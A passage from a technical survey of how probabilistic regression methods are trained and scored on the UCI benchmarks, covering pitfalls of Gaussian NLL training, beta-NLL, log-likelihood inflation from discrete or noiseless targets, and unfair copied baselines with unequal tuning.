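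### How training on the Gaussian score can spoil the mean

On several datasets, the squared-error ensemble also had a lower RMSE than networks trained on NLL: 1.61 against 2.09 on Energy, 5.73 against 6.03 on Concrete, and 4.49 against 4.71 on Protein. Its RMSE was higher on Yacht, at 2.78 against 1.58. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed their slightly worse RMSE to training on NLL instead of squared error.

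The mechanism is visible in the gradient. For a predicted mean μ, a network trained on squared error receives a correction proportional to μ − y. A network trained on the Gaussian NLL receives

(μ − y) / σ²

so each case counts in proportion to one over its predicted variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced how this can go wrong. Early in training, the network fits some regions well and others badly. It lowers σ where it does well and raises it where it does badly. If σ² tracks the squared error, the correction becomes roughly 1/(μ − y), so the worst-predicted cases pull least on the mean. The network then explains its failures as noise and has little reason to go back to them.

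"On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks" reports an experiment on a sine curve, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, but the same kind of network trained on NLL still fitted only part of the curve after ten million. The failure persisted across random seeds, and none of the optimiser settings tried got the RMSE below 0.1, ten times the optimum. NLL divides each squared error by the predicted variance σ², so points with a larger σ have less weight in training. A flat line through the sine has an RMSE of about 0.28. If σ matches that error in the flat stretch and is near 0.01 in a well-fitted stretch, a well-fitted point has about 800 times the weight of a point in the flat stretch.

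Because the score is strictly proper, the loss has the right optimum, but that optimum can be hard to reach in training. Giving less weight to high-variance cases is correct when the variance is real noise, because noisy cases carry less information about the mean. *Halo* (2026) relies on this and estimates an input-dependent scale to make time-series point forecasts more accurate. During training, however, a network cannot easily tell noise apart from its own poor fit. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) analyses this problem for data in which some target values are rare, and calls it "optimization laziness".

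Seitzer and colleagues proposed the β-NLL loss, which multiplies each case's NLL by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The correction to the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL, β = 1 gives the squared-error correction, and β = 0.5 weights cases by 1/σ. In the sine example, the 800-fold imbalance shrinks to 28-fold at β = 0.5 and disappears at β = 1. Because the value of this loss does not measure a model's quality, Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary NLL. *Halo* also calls for the full NLL when comparing different distributions.

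On 12 UCI data sets, β-NLL improved the predicted mean, as intended. Plain NLL training statistically tied for the best RMSE on 5 sets, β-NLL with β = 0.5 on 7, β-NLL with β = 1 on 9, and squared-error training on all 12. Log-likelihood improved less, with plain NLL tied for the best on 3 sets and β = 0.5 on 5.

The published table leaves the log-likelihood of the squared-error networks blank, because they state no variance. The baseline fills that gap for the nine sets with a single target:

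| Data set | Cases | RMSE, squared-error training | Its baseline | Plain NLL | β = 0.5 | Student-t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yacht | 308 | 0.78 | −1.17 | −2.86 | −2.47 | −1.23 |
| Boston | 506 | 3.24 | −2.59 | −2.86 | −2.64 | −2.47 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 4.96 | −3.02 | −3.25 | −3.29 | −3.07 |
| Wine (red) | 1,599 | 0.633 | −0.96 | −1.03 | −0.99 | −0.94 |
| Wine (white) | 4,898 | 0.684 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.04 | −1.03 |
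| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.081 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Power | 9,568 | 4.01 | −2.81 | −2.81 | −2.81 | −2.74 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 12.48 | −3.94 | −3.60 | −3.60 | −3.38 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 4.28 | −2.87 | −2.80 | −2.78 | −2.56 |

On the four smallest sets, a squared-error network with one constant predictive width would have beaten both plain NLL and β-NLL. Choosing the width in hindsight could explain the narrow margin on Boston, but not the margins on Concrete and Yacht. Predicted variances help clearly on only Superconductivity and Protein, and slightly on Kin8nm, and each of these sets has more than 8,000 cases. A comparison limited to mean-variance networks can therefore fail to show when none of them beats a constant width.

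### Later remedies

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reviews the other established fixes. Some methods train the mean first and then alternate between mean and variance. Others put a prior on the variance or replace the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution. The "faithful" method trains the mean exactly as squared error would and stops the variance from influencing the shared layers. Another method has the network output the Gaussian's natural parameters instead of its mean and variance. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, uses β-NLL, the faithful method and this natural parameterisation as its representative baselines. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) instead searches over regularisation strengths for networks that fit both the mean and the standard deviation well. Jordahn and colleagues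 object that such tuning is often infeasible for large models.

Jordahn and colleagues attribute most of the problem to overfitting. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, including the noise. The training errors then go to zero, and minimizing the NLL pushes the predicted variances to zero too, which makes them far too small for new data. In their experiments, many existing methods worked well when the network was trained until the mean had converged and all the variances were then multiplied by one factor fitted on held-out data. Without this rescaling, the test NLLs were extremely poor.

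They compared the methods with a network that has a constant variance, also fitted on held-out data. Their own method freezes that network and fits linear variance predictors to its internal layers, again on held-out data. The table gives test NLL (lower is better) for four of their tasks: predicting a song's release year (Year), California house prices, a person's age from a photograph (UTKFace), and a molecule's energy (the U₀ target of QM9).

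| Task | Constant variance | Plain NLL | β-NLL | Faithful | Post hoc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |
| California Housing | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| UTKFace | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| QM9, U₀ | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |

The Year row provides a check on the baseline formula. A network trained with a constant variance scored 3.60, the same figure that the formula gives for PBP, dropout and deep ensembles from their RMSEs. The input-dependent methods scored about 3.35, as the original deep ensemble did. In two very different sets of networks, then, letting the variance depend on the input lowered the negative log-likelihood by about a quarter of a nat on this data set.

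The faithful method did worse than a constant on two of the four tasks. Jordahn and colleagues suggest this is because the variance cannot shape the shared layers, so the network may discard information that is irrelevant to the mean but would have predicted the noise.

The post hoc column isolates uncertainty better than any other in the table because the post hoc method and the constant-variance network make identical point predictions. The difference between them, 0.24 nats on Year and 0.61 on QM9, comes entirely from the predictive distribution around those predictions. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) describes another method with this property. The method replaces a trained network's activation functions with random functions whose mean equals the original activation, which adds uncertainty without changing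 any point prediction. Any gain over the original network therefore comes from the predictive distribution, with no baseline calculation needed to separate it from prediction error.

Jordahn and colleagues did not see the optimisation failure that Seitzer and colleagues described. They suspect that researchers often stop training when the validation NLL is best, which can happen before the mean has converged. Early stopping may well explain some poor results on real data, but it does not explain the failure on the sine curve, where ten million updates were not enough for the mean to converge. The sine curve has almost no noise, so the ratio between the largest and smallest weights can become extreme, and the failure is probably most likely on data like this.

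*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) supports the point about held-out data for networks that infer the hidden parameters of a simulator. Switching from plain NLL to β-NLL with β = 1 raised the test log-likelihood by about 0.9 nats, less than a tenth of the gap to a cross-fitted method, which estimates the variance from the errors of a mean trained on other data. The β-NLL network's predictions were about as accurate as those of the plain NLL network, and it was still overconfident. Reweighting the loss can fix a poorly fitted mean, but it cannot show how large the errors will be on unseen cases.

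### How much one bad miss can cost

Under the Gaussian score, an error of ten stated standard deviations lowers a test case's log-likelihood by 50 nats. On Boston, which has 51 test cases, one such error lowers the average by about 1 nat, nine times dropout's lead over PBP. The same error would lower the average by 0.05 nats on Power, which has 957 test cases, and by 0.001 nats on Year, which has 51,500.

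On the Yacht dataset, plain NLL training had a lower RMSE than any of the β-NLL variants that Seitzer and colleagues tried (1.22 against 1.73 or more), but the worst log-likelihood of the group (−2.86). The log-likelihood's standard deviation across splits was 5.18, which suggests that a few splits with very overconfident misses lowered the average. Training with a loss that directly matches the mean and variance gave a log-likelihood of −11.2, with a standard deviation of 31.

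Even on a large test set, a single extreme error can dominate the average NLL. Jordahn and colleagues tried two versions of their variance predictor on a large pretrained chemistry model, with about 10,000 test molecules in each of three runs. One version had an NLL of −1.36. The other had an NLL of 2.07, with a standard error of 1.93, despite having the lower calibration error. A single error of 260 predicted standard deviations would add about 34,000 nats to the total, enough to raise the average over 10,000 molecules by 3.4 nats, the difference between the two versions.

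Errors of this kind are common where the training data have a gap. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* trained an ensemble on a cosine curve with the middle 30% of the input range left out, then tested it on the whole range. The ensemble's NLL was 36.4, compared with −1.59 for the true distribution. If the ensemble did about as well as the true distribution outside the gap, its NLL inside the gap must have averaged about 127 nats higher than the true distribution's, equivalent to errors of 16 standard deviations.

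This severity is defensible, because a forecaster who treats an outcome as impossible and then sees it happen has made a serious mistake, and in some applications it is the only mistake that matters. But on a test set of 51 cases, a single odd record can decide which method ranks first. Heavier tails greatly reduce the penalty. Under a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a miss of ten scale units adds about 8 nats to the loss of a perfect prediction, compared with 50 under a Gaussian.

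This probably explains part of the Student-t results reported by Seitzer and colleagues. The Student-t networks matched the best log-likelihood on 10 of 12 data sets, but matched the best RMSE on only 5. On Protein they had both the highest log-likelihood in the comparison, −2.56, and the highest RMSE, 4.76.

### When log-likelihood and RMSE disagree

A linear example from Deshpande and colleagues shows that such disagreements can persist however much data there is. They drew inputs x uniformly between 0 and 25 and set y equal to x plus noise from a Laplace distribution with variance 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They then fitted two models to 100,000 cases. The first correctly used a line through the origin for the mean but assumed Gaussian noise. The second correctly assumed Laplace noise but fixed the line's intercept at 0.45.

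On 395,000 test points, the Laplace model had a higher log-likelihood than the Gaussian model (−1.389 versus −1.420, each with a standard error of 0.002), but it also had a higher RMSE (1.025 versus 1.000). The 95% confidence intervals for the two RMSEs did not overlap.

The baseline for an RMSE of 1.000 is −1.419, which matches the Gaussian model's score to within rounding. For the Laplace model's RMSE of 1.025, the baseline is −1.444, or 0.025 nats lower. The Laplace model's better noise shape adds 0.055 nats, so it scores 0.03 higher than the Gaussian model overall. The true distribution would score −1.347, better than both. The Gaussian model is the better choice for someone who needs a single best guess for y, while the Laplace model may be better for someone who needs the probability of a large error. Deshpande and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which goal they have before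 choosing the score.

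## Checking whether a UCI data set suits the score

In the linear example from Deshpande and colleagues, the target can take any real value, but some UCI targets are always whole numbers. Wine's target is a taster's rating, and Year's is the year a song was released.

A density score fails on whole-number targets, such as ratings, because a density has no upper limit. A model can put a narrow spike on each value the target takes. Halving a spike's width doubles its height, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the score of every case that lands on it. The forecast is no more useful, since each rating still has the same probability. A narrower spike always scores higher, so no forecast is best. The proof that the true distribution scores best doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the true distribution has a density, and a whole-number target has none.

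Researchers have known for two decades that a continuous forecast of discrete data can reach an arbitrarily high log-likelihood if it concentrates its probability in small enough intervals. Deshpande and colleagues credit Quiñonero-Candela's group, along with Jukka Kohonen and Jukka Suomela, with showing this. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes an early competition in probabilistic prediction.

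### A forecast that knows nothing about wine

A model that ignores its inputs can place a narrow Gaussian with weight 1/7 and standard deviation s on each of the seven ratings from 3 to 9. Its score on every wine is then −ln 7 − ln s − 0.92.

| Spike width s | Test log-likelihood | Probability within half a point of the true rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −1.26 | 14% |
| 0.1 | −0.56 | 14% |
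| 0.05 | +0.13 | 14% |
| 0.025 | +0.82 | 14% |

On Wine, PBP scored −0.97 and dropout −0.93. Halving the width of the spikes raises the score by 17 times this 0.04 gap, and making them 4% narrower would be enough to cover it. With spikes of width 0.1, the ignorant model already scores higher than both networks, although its RMSE is about 0.9 and dropout's is 0.62.

PBP and dropout did not gain from this, because their predictive distributions are close to one bell curve per wine, with a width of about 0.6, which is far too broad to form spikes. The problem arises when the same column includes a model that has a more flexible distribution or can make its widths very small.

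Repeated values can inflate the score even when the target isn't fully discrete. On Boston, the ten most common prices account for about 18% of the districts. If dropout moved 1% of its probability into ten spikes at those prices, each with a standard deviation of a tenth of a cent, the districts at those prices would gain more than 8 nats each and the others would lose 0.01. The average log-likelihood would rise from −2.46 to roughly −0.95, though the predicted prices would hardly change.

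A variance floor keeps the score from rising without limit, but the floor then determines the score. With a minimum standard deviation of 0.001 rating points, the uninformed Wine model would score 4.04.

### The Wine column in a published table

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) compares its method with many others on nine of the UCI sets. Its scores on Wine vary strikingly. I calculated the last column below by inverting the constant-variance baseline. It gives the RMSE that a Gaussian forecast of constant width would need to get each score.

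| Method | Wine log-likelihood | RMSE needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PBP | −0.97 | 0.64 |
| Dropout | −0.93 | 0.61 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | −0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian process, 50 pseudo-points | −0.67 | 0.47 |
| Deep Gaussian process, 1 hidden layer, 50 pseudo-points | −0.35 | 0.34 |
| Deep Gaussian process, 2 hidden layers, 50 pseudo-points | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| Deep Gaussian process, 2 hidden layers, 100 pseudo-points | +0.37 | 0.17 |

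A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes like layers in a neural network. Pseudo-points are a small set of artificial data points used in place of the full training set to reduce computation.

Wu and colleagues took the Gaussian process rows from a 2016 paper by Thang Bui and others, and they don't mention that the ratings are discrete. It is an inference that this discreteness inflates the scores, but their size supports it. If a forecast spreads its probability evenly across each one-point band around a rating, its density can't exceed 1, so its log-likelihood can't exceed zero. An average of +0.37 therefore requires peaks narrower than the gap between ratings. The difference between dropout's score and +0.37 is 1.30 nats, which is less than a forecast centered on the correct rating would gain from having its width halved twice.

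Some of the lead on Wine may still come from better prediction, though the Wine scores alone can't show how much. The deep Gaussian process that scores +0.37 there also scores 2.31 on Kin8nm, compared with 0.95 for dropout, and Kin8nm has no repeated target values to exploit.

### How common repeated targets are

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, checked 57 regression data sets. In 44 of them, more than half of the target values occur at least twice. Some repetition comes from harmless rounding, so they also measure the share of cases whose target is among the ten most frequent values, which they call the level of discreteness. They left the 13 sets where this share exceeds 0.5 out of their main results.

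Dheur and Ben Taieb's own method trains a network to output a mixture of three Gaussians and adjusts the quantiles during training, all by minimising NLL. They compared it with ordinary NLL training on both NLL and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step at the true answer. Lower is better for both scores. The more discrete the data set, the more their method tended to lower NLL and raise CRPS. They attribute this to the method's ability to put high density on a few values while neglecting the rest of the distribution. When they adjusted the quantiles only after training, the NLL gain on discrete sets was smaller and CRPS worsened less. An average over many data sets can hide this problem, since their overall conclusion held with all 57 sets included, with a significant gain in NLL and a negligible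 loss in CRPS.

Their figures cover all ten sets in the UCI protocol:

| Data set | Target | Share among ten most frequent values | Share occurring more than once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | taster's rating | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Year | release year of a song | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Naval | wear of a ship's turbine plant | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Boston | median home price | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Yacht | drag on a hull | 0.11 | 0.23 |
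| Energy | heating load of a building | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Concrete | compressive strength | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Power | electrical output | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Protein | error of a predicted structure | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Kin8nm | position of a robot arm | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Their Wine set is larger than the usual one because it includes white wines as well as red, but the ratings in both sets are whole numbers.

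A data set suits the score when the step between neighbouring target values is small relative to the error of a good model. Power's output is recorded in steps of 0.01 megawatts and the best networks have an error of about 4 megawatts, so a model would need thousands of narrow spikes in its predictive density to exploit the steps, and no standard method produces them. Wine's step of 1 is larger than the typical error. Year lies between them, with a step of 1 and an error of about 9.

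The argument about rating bands gives a quick check on published scores. If the target is recorded in steps of h, a forecast that is smooth at that scale can't have an average log-likelihood above −ln h, which is 0 for Wine and Year, 2.3 for Boston and 4.6 for Power. A score above this ceiling must come from density peaks narrower than the step.

### Repairs

The most direct repair is to score the probability of an interval instead of the density at a point. For Wine, with F the forecast's cumulative distribution, the score for a case is

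log [ F(y + ½) − F(y − ½) ]

This is the log of a probability, so it never exceeds zero, like the log-likelihood of a classifier that chooses among ratings. The ignorant model scores −1.95 at every width in the table. A Gaussian with dropout's RMSE and a matching constant width would score about −0.95, which is about one nat better. The calculation needs only the cumulative distribution, which is easy to compute for Gaussians and mixtures.

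Adding uniform noise to the target also works. Each rating y becomes a random number between y − ½ and y + ½, in training and in testing, so the target has a density. Spikes then lower the score sharply, because most noisy targets miss them. The ignorant model's score falls to about −4.7 with a spike width of 0.1 and −16.5 with 0.05. Dropout's score would drop by only about 0.1 nats, because the noise raises its RMSE from 0.62 to 0.68. But the score now depends on random draws, so it needs averaging over several.

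CRPS needs no change to the data, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* shows that it is also strictly proper. Reducing the ignorant model's spikes from 0.1 to 0.05 improves its CRPS by less than 0.002 rating points.

The last option is to leave the set out. Dheur and Ben Taieb's threshold of 0.5 would remove Wine and Year from the ten. That seems right for Wine unless the paper uses interval scores, but too strict for Year, the largest set and the only one with many inputs. Checking Year's scores against the ceiling, or scoring one-year intervals, would keep it usable.

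### Targets with almost no noise

Naval, Energy and Yacht have a related problem, which is that their targets contain little noise. Naval's targets come from a simulator of a frigate's propulsion plant and Energy's from simulated buildings, so the inputs determine the targets almost exactly. Yacht's are towing-tank measurements. Kin8nm is also simulated, but its makers added a moderate amount of noise.

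When a target has no noise, a model can keep raising its score by predicting more accurately and narrowing its distribution to match. Each halving of the RMSE, with a matching width, adds 0.69 nats. In the table from Wu and colleagues, the Naval scores run from 3.21 to 7.31. Naval's target moves in steps of 0.001, which puts its ceiling at 6.91. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but careful way of sampling a network's posterior, got the top score, which is above that ceiling. A network that has learned the simulator can do this without deliberately placing spikes on the grid, because its predictions are accurate enough to land there. The gain is real, but it measures how exactly a network can copy a smooth function and is little guide to its performance on noisy data. It also dominates any average over data sets, as it did in the comparison of dropout with deep ensembles.

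Random splits make Yacht easier still. Its 308 cases cover 22 hull shapes at 14 speeds each, so nearly every hull in the test set also appears in the training set at other speeds. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes "gap" versions of the UCI sets, which instead hold out a range of one input's values.

The other weakness is small size. Yacht has only 31 test cases per split, so each case has a 3% weight in the average log-likelihood. Nine of the ten sets have between 4 and 16 input variables, far fewer than the images and text on which neural networks do best.

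It also helps to count the columns and look for duplicate rows, since a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Dheur and Ben Taieb list 9 inputs for Energy and 17 for Naval, one more than the original protocol in each case. Both files have two targets, so the second may have been left among the inputs. If so, the task was much easier, and the scores aren't comparable with older ones.

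### Whether to drop the benchmark

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, argue that UCI should not be the field's main benchmark. They say that its small inputs and networks with a single layer of 50 units steer researchers towards methods that can't scale. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for example, does well on UCI but is impractical on large data.

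Their replacement uses photographs of retinas. A network predicts whether a patient has a sight-threatening disease and refers the cases it is least sure of to a doctor. If the uncertainty is informative, performance on the remaining cases should rise. With no referrals, all the methods had accuracies between 84.2% and 85.3%, so the comparison mostly reflects the quality of their uncertainty estimates. With half the cases referred, accuracy on the rest was 91.3% for MC dropout, 89.9% for deep ensembles and 88.1% for mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. Standard errors were between 0.7 and 1.1 points.

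Filos and colleagues contrast this with the 2016 comparison by Bui and others on UCI, where mean-field variational inference ranked well ahead of dropout. They suggest that some methods had "overfitted" their uncertainty to simple data. Their own UCI table, which takes its figures from other papers, weakens the argument because its results are much the same as those on the retinas. The mean-field method has the worst log-likelihood of the three on seven of nine sets. On Power it matches dropout's RMSE of 4.02, but its log-likelihood is −7.54 against dropout's −2.80, so its error bars must be far too narrow. The two UCI comparisons disagree, perhaps because the mean-field networks differed in implementation and tuning.

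Farquhar later defended part of the benchmark in the thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, even though the thesis's own method does worse on UCI than methods that need more computation. The thesis argues that "completely abandoning UCI may also be a mistake" because regression can fail in ways that classification can't. If every misclassification counts equally, the loss from one wrong answer is limited, while a numerical prediction can be wrong by any amount. Anyone who drops UCI should therefore replace it with other regression tasks.

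Both points seem right, and the second has had less effect. In August 2026 the Technical University of Denmark's *Uncertainty Challenge 2026 challenge presentation 1* (2026) set a task on wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras, with some camera locations held out. Its ranking combines NLL, the Brier score, calibration error, and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The task is far more realistic than Boston Housing, but it is again classification.

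Many papers still use UCI for regression. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (November 2026) reports test NLL and RMSE over 20 random 90/10 splits, and compares each method's average NLL rank with the amount of computation it needs. Ranking stops the Naval data set from dominating the average, but it gives a lead of 0.01 nats the same weight as a lead of 3 nats. One reason papers keep using UCI is that they can copy baseline results from earlier work. *CARD* (2022), which applies diffusion models to regression, had to rerun every Bayesian baseline because it added a new metric to the UCI protocol.

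Larger collections, like the one Dheur and Ben Taieb assembled from UCI, OpenML and an AutoML benchmark, are the obvious alternative for tabular data. They need the same check on the targets, since the 13 data sets with highly discrete targets are spread over all four source suites.

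## Giving every method the same training and tuning

Comparing a new method with a baseline score copied from an earlier paper is fair only if both papers trained and tuned their networks in the same way. Papers that used the UCI datasets often did not meet this condition. Mukhoti and colleagues found that several had trained their new methods until they stopped improving and then compared them with baseline scores from much shorter runs.

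### Timed and converged runs

The original protocol stops training after 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data) and reports running times, so it measures what a method achieves with a given amount of computation. Mukhoti and colleagues call this the timed setting and contrast it with papers that train every network to convergence. Either setting can give a fair ranking, as long as all the results in a table use the same one.

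They name four papers that mixed the two settings. In 2016, Louizos and Welling compared a converged method, the variational matrix Gaussian (VMG), with MC dropout's scores from the timed setting. Springenberg and others compared a converged sampling method, SGHMC, with timed scores for PBP and an older variational method. In 2017, a network with horseshoe priors (HS-BNN) and a variant of PBP with correlated weights (PBP-MV) were each compared only with VMG, not with the dropout baseline.

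*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* describes a search for good settings with 40-epoch runs, followed by final runs of 400 epochs because dropout converges slowly. The aim was to match PBP's running time, but 400 epochs turned out to be too few.

Mukhoti and colleagues retrained dropout for 4,000 epochs on nine of the ten data sets, leaving out Year because tuning on it would take too long. For one version, they chose the settings as the original paper had. For the other, they tried a grid of noise precisions and dropout rates and kept the pair that did best on a random 20% of the training data. The table gives test log-likelihoods. Mukhoti and colleagues copied the VMG and PBP-MV scores from the original papers.

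| Data set | Dropout, 400 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs, tuned | VMG | PBP-MV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | −1.99 | −1.72 | −1.21 | −1.06 | −1.01 |
| Yacht | −1.55 | −1.38 | −1.25 | −1.30 | −1.64 |
| Concrete | −3.04 | −2.97 | −2.93 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Boston | −2.46 | −2.40 | −2.40 | −2.46 | −2.54 |
| Kin8nm | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Naval | 3.80 | 3.91 | 4.45 | 2.46 | 4.85 |
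| Power | −2.80 | −2.79 | −2.80 | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Protein | −2.89 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −2.84 | −2.77 |
| Wine | −0.93 | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.97 |

VMG is ahead of dropout's 400-epoch scores on five of the nine datasets, but ahead of tuned dropout on only two. Its lead on Energy shrinks from 0.93 nats to 0.15, and its lead of 0.25 on Yacht becomes a deficit of 0.05. PBP-MV stays ahead on the same five datasets, but its lead on Energy falls from 0.98 to 0.20. Dropout's scores on Power, Protein and Wine changed by at most 0.02, so PBP-MV's lead of 0.10 on Protein probably isn't due to dropout's short training.

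Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that dropout outperforms VMG, HS-BNN and SGHMC and comes a close second to PBP-MV. Their results don't fully support this. HS-BNN scored 5.52 on Naval, well above tuned dropout, and one version of SGHMC scored −1.10 on Yacht. They also reran and retuned only dropout, and Gal is an author of both the dropout baseline and the study. The evidence shows that the earlier comparisons were unreliable, but not that dropout is the better method.

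The effect of longer training was already public in October 2016, when an update to Gal and Ghahramani's paper gave results for 4,000 epochs. These included −1.72 on Energy and −1.38 on Yacht, the same figures that Mukhoti and colleagues later obtained.

### What the noise precision does

Papers on MC dropout write its constant noise variance σ² as a precision, τ = 1/σ², and fit τ by maximising log-likelihood on validation data. This partly recalibrates the model, because it widens or narrows all the error bars to fit the validation errors. A method that skips this step can have a much lower log-likelihood, even if its predictions are excellent.

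The Energy results show how much training and tuning matter. The baseline column below assumes constant variance and is computed from each RMSE. The two middle rows come from the October 2016 update, which kept the old precision for the longer runs, apparently including those of the network with two hidden layers.

| Dropout on Energy | RMSE | Reported log-likelihood | Baseline | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
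| 400 epochs | 1.66 | −1.99 | −1.93 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 epochs, old precision | 1.09 | −1.72 | −1.51 | 0.21 |
| Two layers, old precision | 0.47 | −1.48 | −0.66 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 epochs, tuned | 0.54 | −1.21 | −0.80 | 0.41 |

A constant σ of 1.8 reproduces the first three scores to within about 0.06 nats. That σ suited a network with an RMSE of 1.66 but is nearly four times too large for one with an RMSE of 0.47. With σ at 1.8, even perfect predictions would score only about −1.5. The two-layer network predicts better than the tuned one-layer network but scores 0.27 nats lower because nobody had refitted its noise level.

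The tuned network is still 0.41 nats below its baseline. A constant σ of about 1.2 would give its score, more than twice its RMSE, so the grid may have contained no precision high enough. Tuning raised the score on Energy mainly by halving the RMSE, from 1.08 to 0.54. Part of the reason may be that in MC dropout the precision also sets the weight decay λ, the penalty on large weights:

λ = p l² / (2Nτ)

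Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, l is a fixed prior length-scale and N is the number of training cases. Raising τ weakens the penalty and lets the network fit more closely. A search over τ therefore changes the predictions as well as the error bars, so a gain in test log-likelihood from tuning τ can come from more accurate predictions.

It is hard to tell from a results table how much of a method's advantage comes from the method and how much from tuning. If the inventor of a method spends a week tuning its noise level and copies the rival's score from an old table, the extra tuning accounts for part of the gap. Fitting a temperature for only one of the classifiers being compared has a similar effect.

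### Copied baselines after 2018

Papers kept copying baselines after Mukhoti and colleagues pointed out the problem in 2018. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite the 2018 study for a fairer comparison but take dropout's scores from that study's untuned 4,000-epoch runs. They tuned the precision for their own method on each of the 20 splits, using 40 search steps with five-fold cross-validation at each step.

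| Data set | Nguyen and colleagues' method | Lead over untuned dropout | Lead over tuned dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | −1.06 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Yacht | −1.14 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Kin8nm | 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Boston | −2.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concrete | −2.97 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

They describe dropout's results on Energy, Kin8nm and Yacht as poor, but the scores they copied are lower than the tuned scores from 2018 by 0.51, 0.17 and 0.13 nats respectively. The deep ensemble scores they report date from 2016, when the networks trained for 40 epochs and had an RMSE of 2.09 on Energy. Their own networks trained for 2,000 epochs and reached 0.47. Copying can also introduce errors. Their table gives dropout 4.76 on Naval, where the 2018 study has 3.91 and 4.45. The neighbouring column, for a method called SLANG, also has 4.76.

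Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich (2024), in *BALI*, treat each layer of a network as a Bayesian linear regression. Their dropout scores match the tuned ones from 2018, which are the right ones to use. They copied the scores of four other methods from the original papers, including PBP's timed scores from 2015. On Yacht, Concrete and Energy, BALI makes 20,000 passes over the training data, one per step, while PBP made 40.

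Differences in noise level matter as much here as differences in training. The next table repeats the baseline calculation for Energy. NNG-MVG is a Bayesian method with correlated weights, and Bayes by Backprop fits a separate Gaussian to each weight.

| Method | RMSE | Reported log-likelihood | Baseline | Reported minus baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BALI | 0.451 | −0.61 | −0.62 | +0.01 |
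| NNG-MVG | 0.485 | −1.42 | −0.70 | −0.73 |
| Dropout, tuned | 0.539 | −1.21 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.565 | −1.50 | −0.85 | −0.65 |
| PBP | 1.804 | −2.04 | −2.01 | −0.03 |

BALI leads NNG-MVG by 0.81 nats. With a well-chosen constant width for both, the lead would be about 0.07, the part due to the difference in RMSE. BALI's lead over dropout would fall from 0.60 to about 0.18. BALI infers its noise level during training and gets it almost exactly right on Energy, which is an advantage for someone who wants to avoid a search. But fitting one number on held-out data would give the other methods most of the same benefit. On Yacht, refitting dropout's width would remove about half of BALI's 0.51-nat lead. On Concrete and Wine, dropout already scores higher.

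Other recent papers have moved towards common set-ups. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* uses two hidden layers of 50 units and a predicted noise variance for every method in its UCI comparison. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* uses one layer of 50 units throughout. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) takes its ordinary 10% test splits from Mukhoti and colleagues and adds splits that hold out the middle of an input's range.

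Scores from these papers still can't be copied directly into another paper's table, because training set sizes differ. After its 80/20 split, the energy-score paper sets aside a fifth of the training cases for validation, which leaves 64% of the data for training. On Yacht that is about 197 cases, compared with 277 under the original protocol.

Shared code helps, but it doesn't ensure that every method is tuned equally. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, runs many methods on the same 50-unit network. Its dropout runs use a fixed rate of 0.1 and ten passes, so a user could still compare an untuned dropout network with their own carefully tuned method.

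### Test data and search budgets

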